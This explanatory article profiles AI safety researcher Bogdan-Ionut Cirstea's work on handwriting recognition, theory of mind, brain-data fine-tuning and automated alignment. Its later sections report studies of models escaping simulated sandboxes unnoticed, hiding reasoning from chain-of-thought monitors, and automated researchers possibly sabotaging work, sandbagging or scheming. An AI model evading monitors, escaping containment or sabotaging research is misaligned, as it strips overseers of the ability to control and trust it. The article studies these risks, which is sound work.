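# Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea: academic training, move into AI safety research, and forum writing

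## What did Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea study, and what was his academic research?

Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea is a machine-learning researcher who works on the safety of advanced AI. Readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers discuss AI risk, know him mainly for arguing that AI systems should do much of the work of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. He is also interested in using recordings of brain activity to align language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind current chatbots and AI agents. On his profile page, *Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea*, at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, he calls himself an independent researcher in AI existential safety. Independent researchers work on grants or savings, without a post at a university, company or institute.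 Existential safety concerns the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

His academic work began a good way from all this. The computer-science bibliography dblp's *Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea* lists ten publications under his name from 2013 to 2024, and everything in it up to 2018 concerns metaphor or handwriting. (Some publishers print the surname as Cîrstea.)

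### Metaphors and handwriting, 2013 to 2018

The earliest item is *Metaphor Detection*, a conference paper on getting computers to spot figurative language. Cirstea and Chiru (2013) reviewed the existing theories and programs, then built collections of examples for three kinds of metaphor: statements that one thing is another ("time is money"), phrases joined by "of" ("a mountain of debt"), and verbs used figuratively ("the news sank the share price"). For the "is" and "of" metaphors, they trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort items from labeled examples, on features of word meaning. The paper's keywords include measures of concreteness and similarity, which might help because a mismatch between an abstract word like "debt" and a concrete one like "mountain" can signal a metaphor. For verbs, they instead used the features that programs ordinarily use to sort texts by topic. The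 paper's catalog entry gives one author affiliation, the mathematics department of ENS Cachan in France, but no degree or position.

By 2016 he had moved to images of handwriting and was publishing with Laurence Likforman-Sulem. They used convolutional neural networks, which slide small learned filters across an image and build up from edges and strokes to whole shapes. In *Improving a deep convolutional neural network architecture for character recognition* (2016), they took an existing network of this type and tried different activation functions (which turn each unit's input into an output), optimization algorithms (which adjust the weights during training) and regularization methods (which stop a network from memorizing its training examples). They tested these changes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

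The resulting network misclassified 38 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, an error rate of 0.38%. This slightly improved on the best result then known for a single model without data augmentation, though at this error rate a slight improvement means only a few more digits classified correctly. Researchers can usually lower the error further by averaging several networks or by augmentation, which means adding shifted and distorted copies of the training images. The work is careful tuning of known components and isn't presented as a new method.

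The other two 2016 papers propose a new variation on the spatial transformer. Ordinary convolutional networks have trouble recognizing objects that are small, off-center or tilted. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) introduced a module that can pick out the relevant region of an image and bring it into a standard pose before classification, which makes the later layers' job easier. An example from the makers of the computer-vision library VLFeat, also titled *Spatial Transformer Networks*, breaks the system into three parts.

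A localization network looks at the image and outputs six numbers, written $\theta_{11}$ to $\theta_{23}$. These define an affine transformation, a family that includes shifting, scaling, rotating and slanting. For every pixel position $(x_t, y_t)$ in the corrected image, they give the place $(x_s, y_s)$ in the original from which to fetch its value:

$$x_s = \theta_{11}x_t + \theta_{12}y_t + \theta_{13}, \qquad y_s = \theta_{21}x_t + \theta_{22}y_t + \theta_{23}$$

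If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, setting $\theta_{11}$ and $\theta_{22}$ to 0.5 and the rest to zero samples only the middle of the image and enlarges it twofold. Raising $\theta_{13}$ to 0.5 then moves the sampled region to the right-hand edge. The mixed terms $\theta_{12}$ and $\theta_{21}$ allow rotation.

The computed positions mostly fall between pixels, so a second component, the bilinear sampler, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. A classification network then labels the corrected image. Because the averaging is smooth, a small change in any of the six numbers changes the output slightly, so the ordinary training procedure can be used to adjust them. The localization network learns to find the digit without anyone marking its position, because finding it lowers the classification error. On cluttered MNIST, a harder variant in which the digits are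 surrounded by visual noise, VLFeat reports a test error of 5.7% with the transformer, significantly better than with the classification network alone.

In this design the localization and classification networks each have their own weights. Cirstea and Likforman-Sulem's French conference paper of March 2016, *Tied spatial transformer networks for character recognition*, describes an architecture in which "most of the weights are tied", meaning that both networks use the same learned numbers. The networks must still differ somewhat, because one outputs six transformation parameters and the other outputs a score for each digit. The intuition is that a filter that responds to a pen stroke should be useful both for finding a digit and for identifying it.

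The fuller version, *Tied spatial transformer networks for digit recognition* (Cîrstea and Likforman-Sulem, 2016), appeared that October. It compared the tied system on cluttered MNIST with an untied system of the same layout and with the classification network working on unprocessed images. The tied system did better than both. The abstract gives no error rates, and the 0.38% in the earlier paper came from a different network, without tied transformers, on the cleaner dataset. Cîrstea and Likforman-Sulem conjectured that tying helps by acting as regularization, and reported that further experiments seemed to support this. The conjecture is plausible because an untied system of the same layout has nearly twice as many free weights, and so more room to memorize noise. But sharing weights also means that each filter is trained on both tasks at once, which could produce the same ranking. Cluttered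 MNIST is also an artificial test that differs considerably from a page of real handwriting.

In *Transcription of Spanish historical handwritten documents with deep neural networks*, Granell, Chammas and colleagues (2018) worked on Rodrigo, a public dataset of scans from an old Spanish manuscript. Old texts contain many words that are missing from the software's dictionary, and suitable outside word lists may not exist. The team therefore combined an optical model, which recognizes the handwriting, with a language model built from pieces smaller than words. The system can assemble these pieces into words it has never seen, which a system that stores only whole words can't do. The list of pieces is also shorter than a list of whole words and covers more of the text.

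They tried this first with hidden Markov models, an older statistical method for reading sequences. Using fragments gave lower word and character error rates than using whole words, and recognized unfamiliar words more accurately. (Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcription divided by the number of words in the correct text, and character error rate is the same for letters.) Then they moved to neural networks. A convolutional recurrent network, which extracts visual features with convolutional filters and then reads them in order along the line, had the lowest error rates on the dataset and recognized unfamiliar words significantly better. Cirstea is the last of six authors, who include Likforman-Sulem, and the paper's summary does not describe each author's contribution, so it is hard to tell how much of the work is his.

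He received his doctorate in the same year from Télécom Paris, a French engineering school, with a thesis titled *Contributions to handwriting recognition using deep neural networks and quantum computing*. The deep-learning part of the title closely matches his 2016 papers. None of his listed articles corresponds to the quantum computing part, and the dblp entry gives only the title, school and year, so it is unclear how the thesis used quantum computing.

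### Theory of mind at Oxford Brookes

Cirstea's first publication involving neuroscience was a short 2020 article in the journal *Psychological Medicine*, which dblp does not list. In *Knowing me, knowing you*, Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues (2020) argued that machines which share spaces with people need some theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. Of the four authors, Fabio Cuzzolin is at Oxford Brookes University and Barbara Sahakian is in the psychiatry department at Cambridge. Their running example is a self-driving car approaching children on the pavement. A program that extrapolates from past motion will predict that the children will keep walking, while a human driver who notices an ice cream van across the road will slow down in case they run to it.

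Cuzzolin and colleagues gave two answers to the objection that a large enough network might pick this up from examples without anyone building it in. The first concerned the amount of data needed. A well-known network had learned to pass a test of false belief, but it needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby, and an infant learning that way would need some 175,000 labeled demonstrations a day. This answer depends on the state of the technology and shows only that one system in one set-up was inefficient. The second was a mathematical result about what behavior can reveal, which Cirstea's next paper discussed at much greater length.

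That paper was a long review, *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022). Christelle Langley, its first author, is at Cambridge with Sahakian. The review and an editorial that the same four people published a month later both list Cirstea in the School of Engineering, Computing and Mathematics at Oxford Brookes. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, paid for his and Langley's work through a grant to Cuzzolin and Sahakian. Neither paper gives his job title, and his publications don't show when he joined or left Oxford Brookes, when he began his doctorate, or which degrees he took before it.

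The first half of the review covers human theory of mind. Children acquire it in stages, through language and contact with other people, and typically understand that someone else can hold a false belief at around age three or four. Brain imaging shows activity in many regions, but a meta-analysis that Langley and colleagues rely on found that the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporo-parietal junction were active in every type of task. They conclude that human theory of mind is an integrated skill that keeps developing, while AI researchers have mostly modeled parts of it, such as recognizing emotions from faces.

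The second half is about machines, particularly inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, and the system works out a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes what someone does and tries to infer the reward that would explain it. This bears on alignment because, if developers cannot write down everything people want, a system that could infer it from people's behavior would be very useful.

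A person's behavior is not enough to determine what they want. Even for a perfectly rational person, many different rewards would make the same behavior optimal. People are also not perfectly rational, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that this makes the problem much worse. Write a person's policy as $\pi = p(R)$, where $R$ is what the person wants and $p$ is the planner, the process that turns wants into actions. An observer sees only $\pi$. Someone who keeps eating cake may want cake and pursue it sensibly, or may want to be thin and have little self-control. In the extreme case, a planner that always picks the best action for $R$ yields the same policy as one that always picks the worst action for $-R$. Infinitely many pairs of $p$ and $R$ fit any policy, so more observation does not help, even if the observer knows how the person would act in every possible situation.

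A preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem either. The true planner is complicated because it has to contain all the quirks of human judgment, so there is no reason to expect the simplest pair to be the right one. Whatever pair an algorithm infers, nobody can rule out that acting on it would bring at least half of the worst possible regret, where regret is how much reward a policy loses compared with the best one available.

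Langley and colleagues reviewed several ways around this problem, each of which requires something that behavior alone does not provide. One method imitates an expert without recovering the reward, but it assumes that the expert is close to optimal and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Another tries to learn the person's biases and then remove them. A third infers a person's mistaken beliefs about the world, provided the system can first observe tasks where the reward is known. Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing "normative assumptions", and where to get good ones is an open question.

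The review proposes looking in the brain for the assumptions people use to infer what others want. People make these inferences imperfectly but well enough to live together, so they must share some of these assumptions. If the shared assumptions come from genes or upbringing and show up in the brain regions that handle theory of mind, researchers might extract them, or train a system on brain data so that it learns them.

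This is a reasonable argument for a research program, but it has a gap. Imaging studies can show where the brain does something without revealing what assumptions it uses, and someone still has to decide which brain activity counts as "preference" and which as "bias", just as they would with actions. There was also little evidence at the time that the approach could work. The review's example of a model built on knowledge of brain regions had passed two simple false-belief tasks. The theorem also covers only behavior, so it doesn't rule out cheaper sources of information than scanners, such as asking people what they want or having them compare outcomes.

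The editorial *Theory of Mind in Humans and in Machines* (Langley, Cîrstea and colleagues, 2022) makes the link to alignment more directly. It introduces five articles on theory of mind and ends by considering AI systems that can infer human preferences and are also "motivated to respect" them. It calls human theory of mind "an obvious place to look for ideas" for building such systems. Inferring preferences is a separate problem from respecting them, since a con artist can read people well and still exploit them, and nearly everything in the review concerns inference. Cirstea later helped to test whether brain data could help with more than inference, in experiments that trained language models on brain recordings of people making moral judgments.

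## How did he move into AI safety, who supported him, and what did his research teams find?

### From a university post to independent research

Cirstea moved into AI safety over several years, probably starting while he was still at Oxford Brookes. The main source is his *How promising is automating alignment research?* (November 2023), a project proposal for AI Safety Camp, an online program that forms teams around research ideas. In it, he reported about a year of full-time alignment research, a couple of additional years part-time, and about two and a half years of part-time field-building (bringing people into the field and training them). That puts the start of his field-building around spring 2021, before his 2022 papers from Oxford Brookes.

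As part of his field-building, he led discussions of the ideas behind alignment for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, and for AI safety bootcamps. In the proposal, he thanks participants at bootcamps in France, Germany and Switzerland for their feedback.

His full-time year probably coincided with a grant from the Center on Long-Term Risk. The center works on worst-case risks from advanced AI, focusing on conflict and cooperation, according to Giving What We Can's donor page, *Center on Long-Term Risk Fund*. The center's own *CLR Fund* page lists a £43,000 grant to Cirstea, paid on August 4, 2022, for a year-long research project on short AI timelines, the view that very powerful AI could arrive soon. The fund aims to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Cirstea later wrote that the center had funded most of the work that became his 2023 proposal.

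By then he was calling himself an independent researcher and planning another round of funding applications. Their outcome is unclear. The Center on Long-Term Risk's grant list, which runs to March 2026, shows no second grant to him, and his recent forum comments don't mention an employer or funder. His Foresight Institute profile doesn't list a role, date or grant, so his connection to the institute is also unclear.

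### Training language models on recordings of moral judgment

Cirstea proposed and supervised one of the fourteen projects at AI Safety Camp (2023). He had developed early versions of the idea as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford Brookes, with feedback from his coauthors Cuzzolin, Langley and Sahakian. The team posted its results on LessWrong in February 2024 and followed with a paper that November.

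Earlier researchers had found that activity inside language models partly resembles activity in the brains of people reading the same text. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) asked whether this holds for moral reasoning, and whether training on brain recordings could strengthen the resemblance. They also hoped this training would improve the models' moral judgments. A label such as "wrong" gives only a person's conclusion, while a recording made as the person was deciding might contain some trace of how they reached it.

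The recordings came from a 2013 study by Koster-Hale and colleagues. Volunteers read short scenarios describing moral, immoral or neutral actions and rated each action on a four-point scale. Meanwhile, a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner tracked their blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. Raw scans can contain more than 200,000 measurement points, far too many for the models to predict, so the team used a version that another group had condensed to 1,024 brain regions.

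They then fine-tuned four BERT-type models, meaning they trained existing models further on a smaller, chosen set of data. BERT-type models read a whole text at once and are better suited to classifying text than to writing it. The four ranged from 108 million to 864 million parameters. Each model summarizes its input in the output for one special token, and the team attached two small prediction layers to that output. One predicted the 1,024 brain readings for a scenario, and the other answered questions from the "common sense" part of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. The team tried training on both kinds of data together, on one after the other, and on ETHICS alone. They also tried four ways of picking moments from each scan, and readings from near the end of the scenario tended to give the best accuracy.

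To measure resemblance they used a brain score. They fed the model a set of scenarios, recorded the activity in one of its layers, and fitted a regression that predicts the brain readings from that activity. They then applied the regression to scenarios it had not seen and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured readings:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})(\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}}$$

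Here $y_i$ is a measured reading and $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for it. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Averaging over layers gives one score for the whole model.

The team did 450 fine-tuning runs, which took 292 hours and produced 1,082 models. The brain data did not consistently improve accuracy. The table gives mean accuracies for the runs that Karpov and colleagues reported, on the ordinary ETHICS test questions and on a harder set.

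| Model | Runs (ETHICS only / with fMRI) | Test set, ETHICS only | Test set, with fMRI | Hard set, ETHICS only | Hard set, with fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 7 / 35 | 58.3% | 57.0% | 52.3% | 47.3% |
| BERT-large | 16 / 28 | 59.2% | 62.0% | 52.5% | 53.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 18 / 4 | 79.0% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 3 / 9 | 64.1% | 52.9% | 59.5% | 51.8% |

The team singled out BERT-large as the exception, with a gain of nearly three points on the test set and about one on the hard set. Both gains lie well within the error range. BERT-large's test accuracy without brain data varied from roughly 44% to 79%, so a three-point difference in averages means very little. RoBERTa-large also improved slightly, but only four of its runs used brain data. DeBERTa's large apparent loss isn't much more informative. Its three runs on ETHICS alone averaged 64.1%, but the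 best reached 92.3%, so some runs evidently learned the task and others hardly did.

Brain scores barely changed either. DeBERTa scored 0.271 before fine-tuning and 0.273 after training on both datasets. BERT-large fell from 0.217 to 0.213 and RoBERTa-large from 0.173 to 0.156. The standard deviations were all around 0.1. The team also used brain regions associated with vision as a control, because training on moral judgments shouldn't improve predictions there. The models did no better in the regions of interest than in the visual ones.

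Karpov and colleagues concluded that the field needs larger datasets on moral reasoning and more effective fine-tuning. They took the result as a sign that the task is hard, but not as strong evidence that brain data can't help with alignment. Their caution seems right, because the fine-tuned models never became measurably more brain-like, so the experiment couldn't show whether a more brain-like model would make better moral judgments. A shortage of data is only one possible reason for the result. The models had to predict readings from the whole brain through a single token's output, and the team didn't try training only on the regions most relevant to moral judgment.

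Artem Karpov implemented the fine-tuning and did most of the data processing, and Seong Hah Cho, Austin Meek and Raymond Koopmanschap worked on the brain scores. The paper credits Cirstea with "most of the conceptual work, supervision, paper editing". The sixth author, Lucy Farnik, worked on possible extensions. Meek, Karpov and colleagues (2024) presented the paper at UniReps, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

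### What later work with brain data found

Other groups have since managed the step at which this project failed, fine-tuning a model to predict brain activity, which they usually call *brain-tuning*. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) trained speech models on recordings from several people at once. This raised the match with brain activity by up to 50% and cut the fMRI data required to a fifth. The models also got better at tasks involving meaning. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) used up to 100 recorded stories per person. Predictions of fMRI improved with more stories, which fits the Camp team's complaint about data, although even small datasets brought gains. The fine-tuned models were also better at predicting ECoG, a much faster signal recorded by electrodes on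 the surface of the brain.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, instead made models worse at predicting brain activity. They trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to keep predicting text well while removing information that helps predict fMRI recordings of people reading stories. Control models went through the same procedure with the recordings shuffled so that they no longer matched the text. On more than 200 language tasks, the models stripped of brain-related information did significantly worse than the controls overall. The effect was weaker for GPT-2, where it narrowly missed statistical significance on one set of recordings and was inconsistent on the other. Models trained to predict brain activity more accurately improved on the language tasks, especially those involving grammar and meaning.

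The shuffled control rules out damage from the training procedure. But brain activity during reading depends on the words and their meaning, so removing whatever predicts it may remove knowledge of language. It doesn't follow that brain recordings contain something useful that a model couldn't get from more text.

The most relevant later result is on logic. Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, used scans of ten people solving 70 short deductive problems. They first fitted a linear map $W$ from a model's internal state $x$ to the brain readings $y$ for the same problem. Then they calculated which change in $x$ would make the predicted readings more similar to the real ones:

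$$g(x) = \nabla_x S(Wx, y) = W^{\top}\,\nabla_{Wx} S$$

$S$ measures similarity, and $g$ is the direction in which to push the model's state. They used such directions to nudge a model while it was answering and as a target for fine-tuning.

Nudging corrected every wrong answer in the six models tested, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the procedure checked every few steps whether the answer had become correct and stopped as soon as it had. Random signals worked less well under the same procedure, so the brain data did contribute something. The fine-tuning results are better evidence. Across ten models, adding brain data to ordinary training on correct answers raised accuracy on new problems by an average of 2.2 percentage points, with gains from 0.5 to 6.4 points. The largest gain, 13.2 points, was for one model on a different type of logic problem and compares the best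 of five runs for each method.

This result came from only ten people and 70 problems, which suggests that the Camp team's difficulty wasn't only a shortage of data. Xiao and colleagues drew on brain regions known to take part in deduction and worked on the models' intermediate layers, while the Camp team tried to make one output reproduce activity across the whole brain. The tasks also differed, because moral questions often lack the definite right answers that logic problems have.

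Two papers give reasons for caution about the whole approach. In *The Capacity of Thought* (2026), researchers gave a small Llama model fMRI data to test whether it could reconstruct the meaning of what a person was hearing. The model made little use of the noisy brain signal and produced plausible text from language patterns it had already learned. Someone who saw only the output might have thought the model was decoding the scans, so the paper calls for "rigorous blind controls" in future work. Brain recordings may also be an expensive way to get information that behavior already provides. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* presents Centaur, a version of Llama trained only on people's behavior in experiments. Centaur's internal activity was better than the original Llama's at predicting fMRI recordings from 94 people making choices.

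None of these experiments trained a model on brain recordings of moral judgments. The article *Human brain data* proposes a similar approach, in which developers would add brain signals for value, confidence or conflict to the human ratings they now use to align models. It suggests scalp electrodes as a cheaper option than fMRI. The idea remains a proposal, but Cirstea is still interested in it. In his forum comments, he has cited the work on logic and asked whether brain data could reduce the number of examples needed to learn human preferences. He also describes using brain data for alignment as one of the more speculative ways to make AI systems safer.

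### Which features reinforcement learning picks up

Cirstea supervised his other team project of 2023, which was unrelated to brains, at AI Safety Hub Labs, a program in which groups of early-career researchers complete a safety project with a more senior supervisor. That summer's round lasted 12 weeks and was unpaid because of funding constraints (AI Safety Hub, 2023). The resulting paper lists Cirstea last of seven authors and doesn't describe their individual contributions.

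Developers commonly train a language model on text, then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs that people or another model rate highly. More than one rule of behavior usually earns the same reward in training, so a model might learn the rule its developers intended or another that leads to different behavior later. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model tends to learn whichever rule depends on something it can already detect easily. Other researchers had found this tendency in ordinary fine-tuning on labeled examples.

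In one of their tasks, GPT-2 had to continue a movie review from a prompt that began with a rating out of ten. The model earned reward for writing something positive if the rating was high, or something negative if it was low. The rating is therefore the target feature, the one that determines the reward. Some prompts also had the word "review" after the rating. This is a spurious feature, which can occur together with the target but has no effect on the reward.

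If every high rating in training comes with the word "review" and no low rating does, a model that relies on the rating and a model that relies on the word earn the same reward. But when a test prompt combines a low rating with the word "review", the model that relies on the word writes something positive and loses reward.

The only training prompts that can separate the two rules are those with the spurious feature and without the target. Cruz and colleagues call their share of the training data the evidence against the spurious feature:

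$$p = \frac{|D_{s\text{-only}}|}{|D|}$$

The remaining prompts are split equally between those with both features and those with neither. With 24,576 training prompts and $p = 0.05$, about 1,230 prompts pair a low rating with the word "review".

Extractability is how easily a model can detect a feature before reinforcement learning starts. To measure it, the team trained a classifier to recognize the feature and calculated the minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the inputs. A classifier that becomes accurate quickly needs few bits, so a low MDL means the feature is easy to detect. The MDL was 117 for the word "review", the spurious feature, and 207 for the rating, the target. Relative extractability is the spurious feature's MDL divided by the target's, here $117/207 \approx 0.57$. A value below 1 means the spurious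 feature is easier to detect.

The table compares this task with three others. The last column gives the evidence the model needed before it earned high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Relative extractability | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
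| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" at the start | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| A dash at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

The first and last tasks use the same two features with their roles swapped. When the dash determined the reward, the model learned to use it even though no training prompts contradicted the number of spaces. But it learned to use the number of spaces only once half of the training prompts contradicted the dash.

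With no evidence ($p = 0$), average reward on the prompts that separate the two features rose with relative extractability. Cruz and colleagues plot the correlations and report that they are statistically significant, but give no coefficients. The main version covers only six tasks, though the same pattern appeared with a larger GPT-2, a second set of tasks involving toxic text, and a much smaller model trained on strings of digits.

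Adding evidence had more mixed results. It usually taught the model to ignore the spurious feature, but often didn't teach it to follow the target when the target appeared alone. In the task with the hard-to-detect spaces, large amounts of evidence made the model worse on prompts with both features. The model may have learned to write negative text every time because prompts calling for positive text had become rare. The team discarded runs in which training had failed on the simplest prompts. They considered this normal practice, but it means the results cover only successful training.

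The project's broader concern was deceptive misalignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim. If reinforcement learning favors what a model already represents well, then what it learns from text beforehand matters a great deal. A commenter on AI Safety Hub's announcement was hopeful, reasoning that models understand human values before they begin to pursue goals, so training is more likely to make them optimize for those values. That depends on whether human values are easier for a model to detect than alternatives that earn the same reward, such as whatever pleases the rater. The project's tests with dashes and movie ratings can't settle this. The largest model in the study had 774 million parameters, and AI Safety Hub warned in its summary that a much longer period of reinforcement learning could teach a model undesirable concepts it didn't have at the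 start.

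## What has he argued on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and how well does it hold up?

### The forum record

Most of Cirstea's posts are linkposts, short notes that link to a paper or article published elsewhere. A copy of his LessWrong profile from around May 2024 shows his twenty newest posts, all from the preceding eleven months, and seventeen of them are linkposts. About half of the linkposts lead to research on similarities between neural networks and human brains or concepts, such as *Large Language Models Converge on Brain-Like Word Representations*. The other three posts are his AI Safety Camp proposal, his team's write-up of the moral-reasoning experiment, and his shortform, a running thread of brief notes with 81 comments at the time. Since then he has mainly written shortform notes and comments, and the latest mention AI models released in 2026.

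The profile showed 675 karma, the running total of readers' votes on his posts and comments, with established users' votes counting for more. Karma measures how well forum readers received his writing, not whether he was right. His most popular linkpost, with 42 points, was about how AI researchers cope psychologically with catastrophic risks. The proposal containing his main argument got four points. He has been less active on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site for people trying to do as much good as possible. An undated copy of his profile there, probably from around 2023 judging by the research he discusses, shows 93 karma, one post and 19 comments.

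### Handing the problem to AI researchers

Cirstea modeled that four-point proposal, *How promising is automating alignment research?*, on OpenAI's 2023 "superalignment" plan. OpenAI aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Cirstea thought the language models of the time looked fairly easy to align, though not robustly, and that companies had commercial reasons to make them helpful. He argued that if AI capable of alignment research arrived soon, it would probably resemble these models, so existing findings about them would still apply. Developers could then run many copies, which he expected to do the equivalent of millions of person-years of alignment research within a couple of months, more than people had ever done. People could therefore delegate the problem of aligning superintelligence,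 and would only need to align the human-level AIs doing the research.

To see what "millions of person-years" involves, let $N$ be the number of copies, $s$ their speed relative to a person, and $t$ the time in years:

$$\text{person-years} = N \times s \times t$$

Doing a million person-years of work in two months ($t = 1/6$) requires $N \times s$ to be 6 million, for example 600,000 copies each working ten times as fast as a person. That only counts thinking time. Experiments also need hardware, and many can't start until others have finished.

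Cirstea said the plan looked especially promising if aligning human-level systems is relatively easy and at least a few months pass between their arrival and serious danger. He also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the estimated chance of human extinction by 2100 fell from 10% to 3% if OpenAI announced by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical problem. He qualified this with "if this prediction were taken at face value". The forecast doesn't show that the plan would cause the whole drop, because OpenAI is most likely to succeed by 2027 if alignment was easy all along.

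His linkposts help explain why he expected the first step to be easy. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that language models and human brains represent language in similar ways, which he took to suggest that models would learn the right goals more or less by default. He granted that making this robust seemed hard. In a later comment, he applied the idea to automated researchers. He said the training data should already contain personas like that of a human-level safety researcher, so a model could adopt one without anyone having to align a superintelligence directly.

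But training data contains bad characters too. Cirstea has discussed a study in which fine-tuning on as few as 36 personality-test items shifted models toward narcissistic, psychopathic and manipulative behavior. He thought the result was compatible with models having learned these traits from human text. If so, a good persona in the data is available to the model, but developers still have to make sure the model adopts it.

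### Will these systems stay easy to oversee?

Cirstea wrote on the Alignment Forum that reaching advanced AI through language models seemed much less scary, at least technically, than the scenarios of a decade earlier, when many people expected it to come from pure reinforcement learning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts, replied that it wasn't much better and "might even be worse", and referred him to another comment for the reasons. The forum's list of Cirstea's comments shows no answer.

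In an earlier exchange with Cirstea, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worried about systems that undergo very long reinforcement learning and reason at length in a form people can't read. Cirstea replied that such systems wouldn't matter much if they came well after safer methods, based mostly on imitating human text, had automated safety research. Greenblatt agreed that they wouldn't matter much in that case, but pointed out that AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, had needed a massive amount of reinforcement learning to get close to the best human players. He considered this only modest evidence, and thought much of the danger lay in the unreadable reasoning itself.

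Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, so another AI system can read it and look for signs of trouble. Cirstea was optimistic that this would last. He cited DeepSeek's R1, whose training pushed its written reasoning toward readability even though the company had said little about safety. He expected better results if developers deliberately tried to keep the reasoning readable.

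Evidence from late 2026 is less encouraging. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested frontier models before release at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gave the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

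In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. A monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

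The math result bears directly on Cirstea's optimism about readable reasoning, but the sandbox result doesn't, since the monitor never read any reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models get better at unwritten reasoning as they get better at predicting text. They expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models grow more intelligent. Cirstea has suggested keeping written reasoning legible by having it rephrased during training. That may help with what a model writes, but it can't make the model write down steps it no longer needs to. Research projects take far longer than 40 minutes, so automated researchers will probably keep putting a good deal of their reasoning in writing for some time, though "by default" now looks too hopeful.

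### Can people judge the research?

Even if the automated researchers are well-behaved, someone still has to tell whether their work is any good. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith supports the same general plan as Cirstea and thinks it has "a real shot", but he lists many ways it could fail. AI systems might secretly sabotage their research or do less than they could. Alignment is a young field, so there may be too few examples and experts to train them with. Even good automated researchers might not get enough time or computing power.

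Carlsmith focuses mostly on evaluation. He is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science and which people have a decent record of judging. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people can often check it only by thinking about it, and alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good. People also usually have some reason to believe that a human colleague is honestly trying to get things right, but such evidence is harder to get for an AI system.

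Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make the more pessimistic case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They imagine each generation of AI agents helping to estimate how likely the next is to be scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming, the estimate could be convincing but badly wrong, because it depends on judgments that people systematically get wrong and can't easily check. One such judgment is how much an honesty test on today's model reveals about a more capable successor.

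Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents may also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that lets the model under test detect the test. And copies of one model share blind spots.

Shared blind spots matter most when someone adds up the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but all rest on one unproven assumption. Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Start with even odds that the model is scheming, and let each paper double the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds reach 1,024 to 1 and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers are worthless and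 the chance returns to 50%:

$$P(\text{scheming}) = 0.9 \times \frac{1}{1025} + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 5.1\%$$

The risk is about fifty times higher, although none of the papers contains a mistake in its own experiments. In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the bad assumption, but here developers might release the model before that happens.

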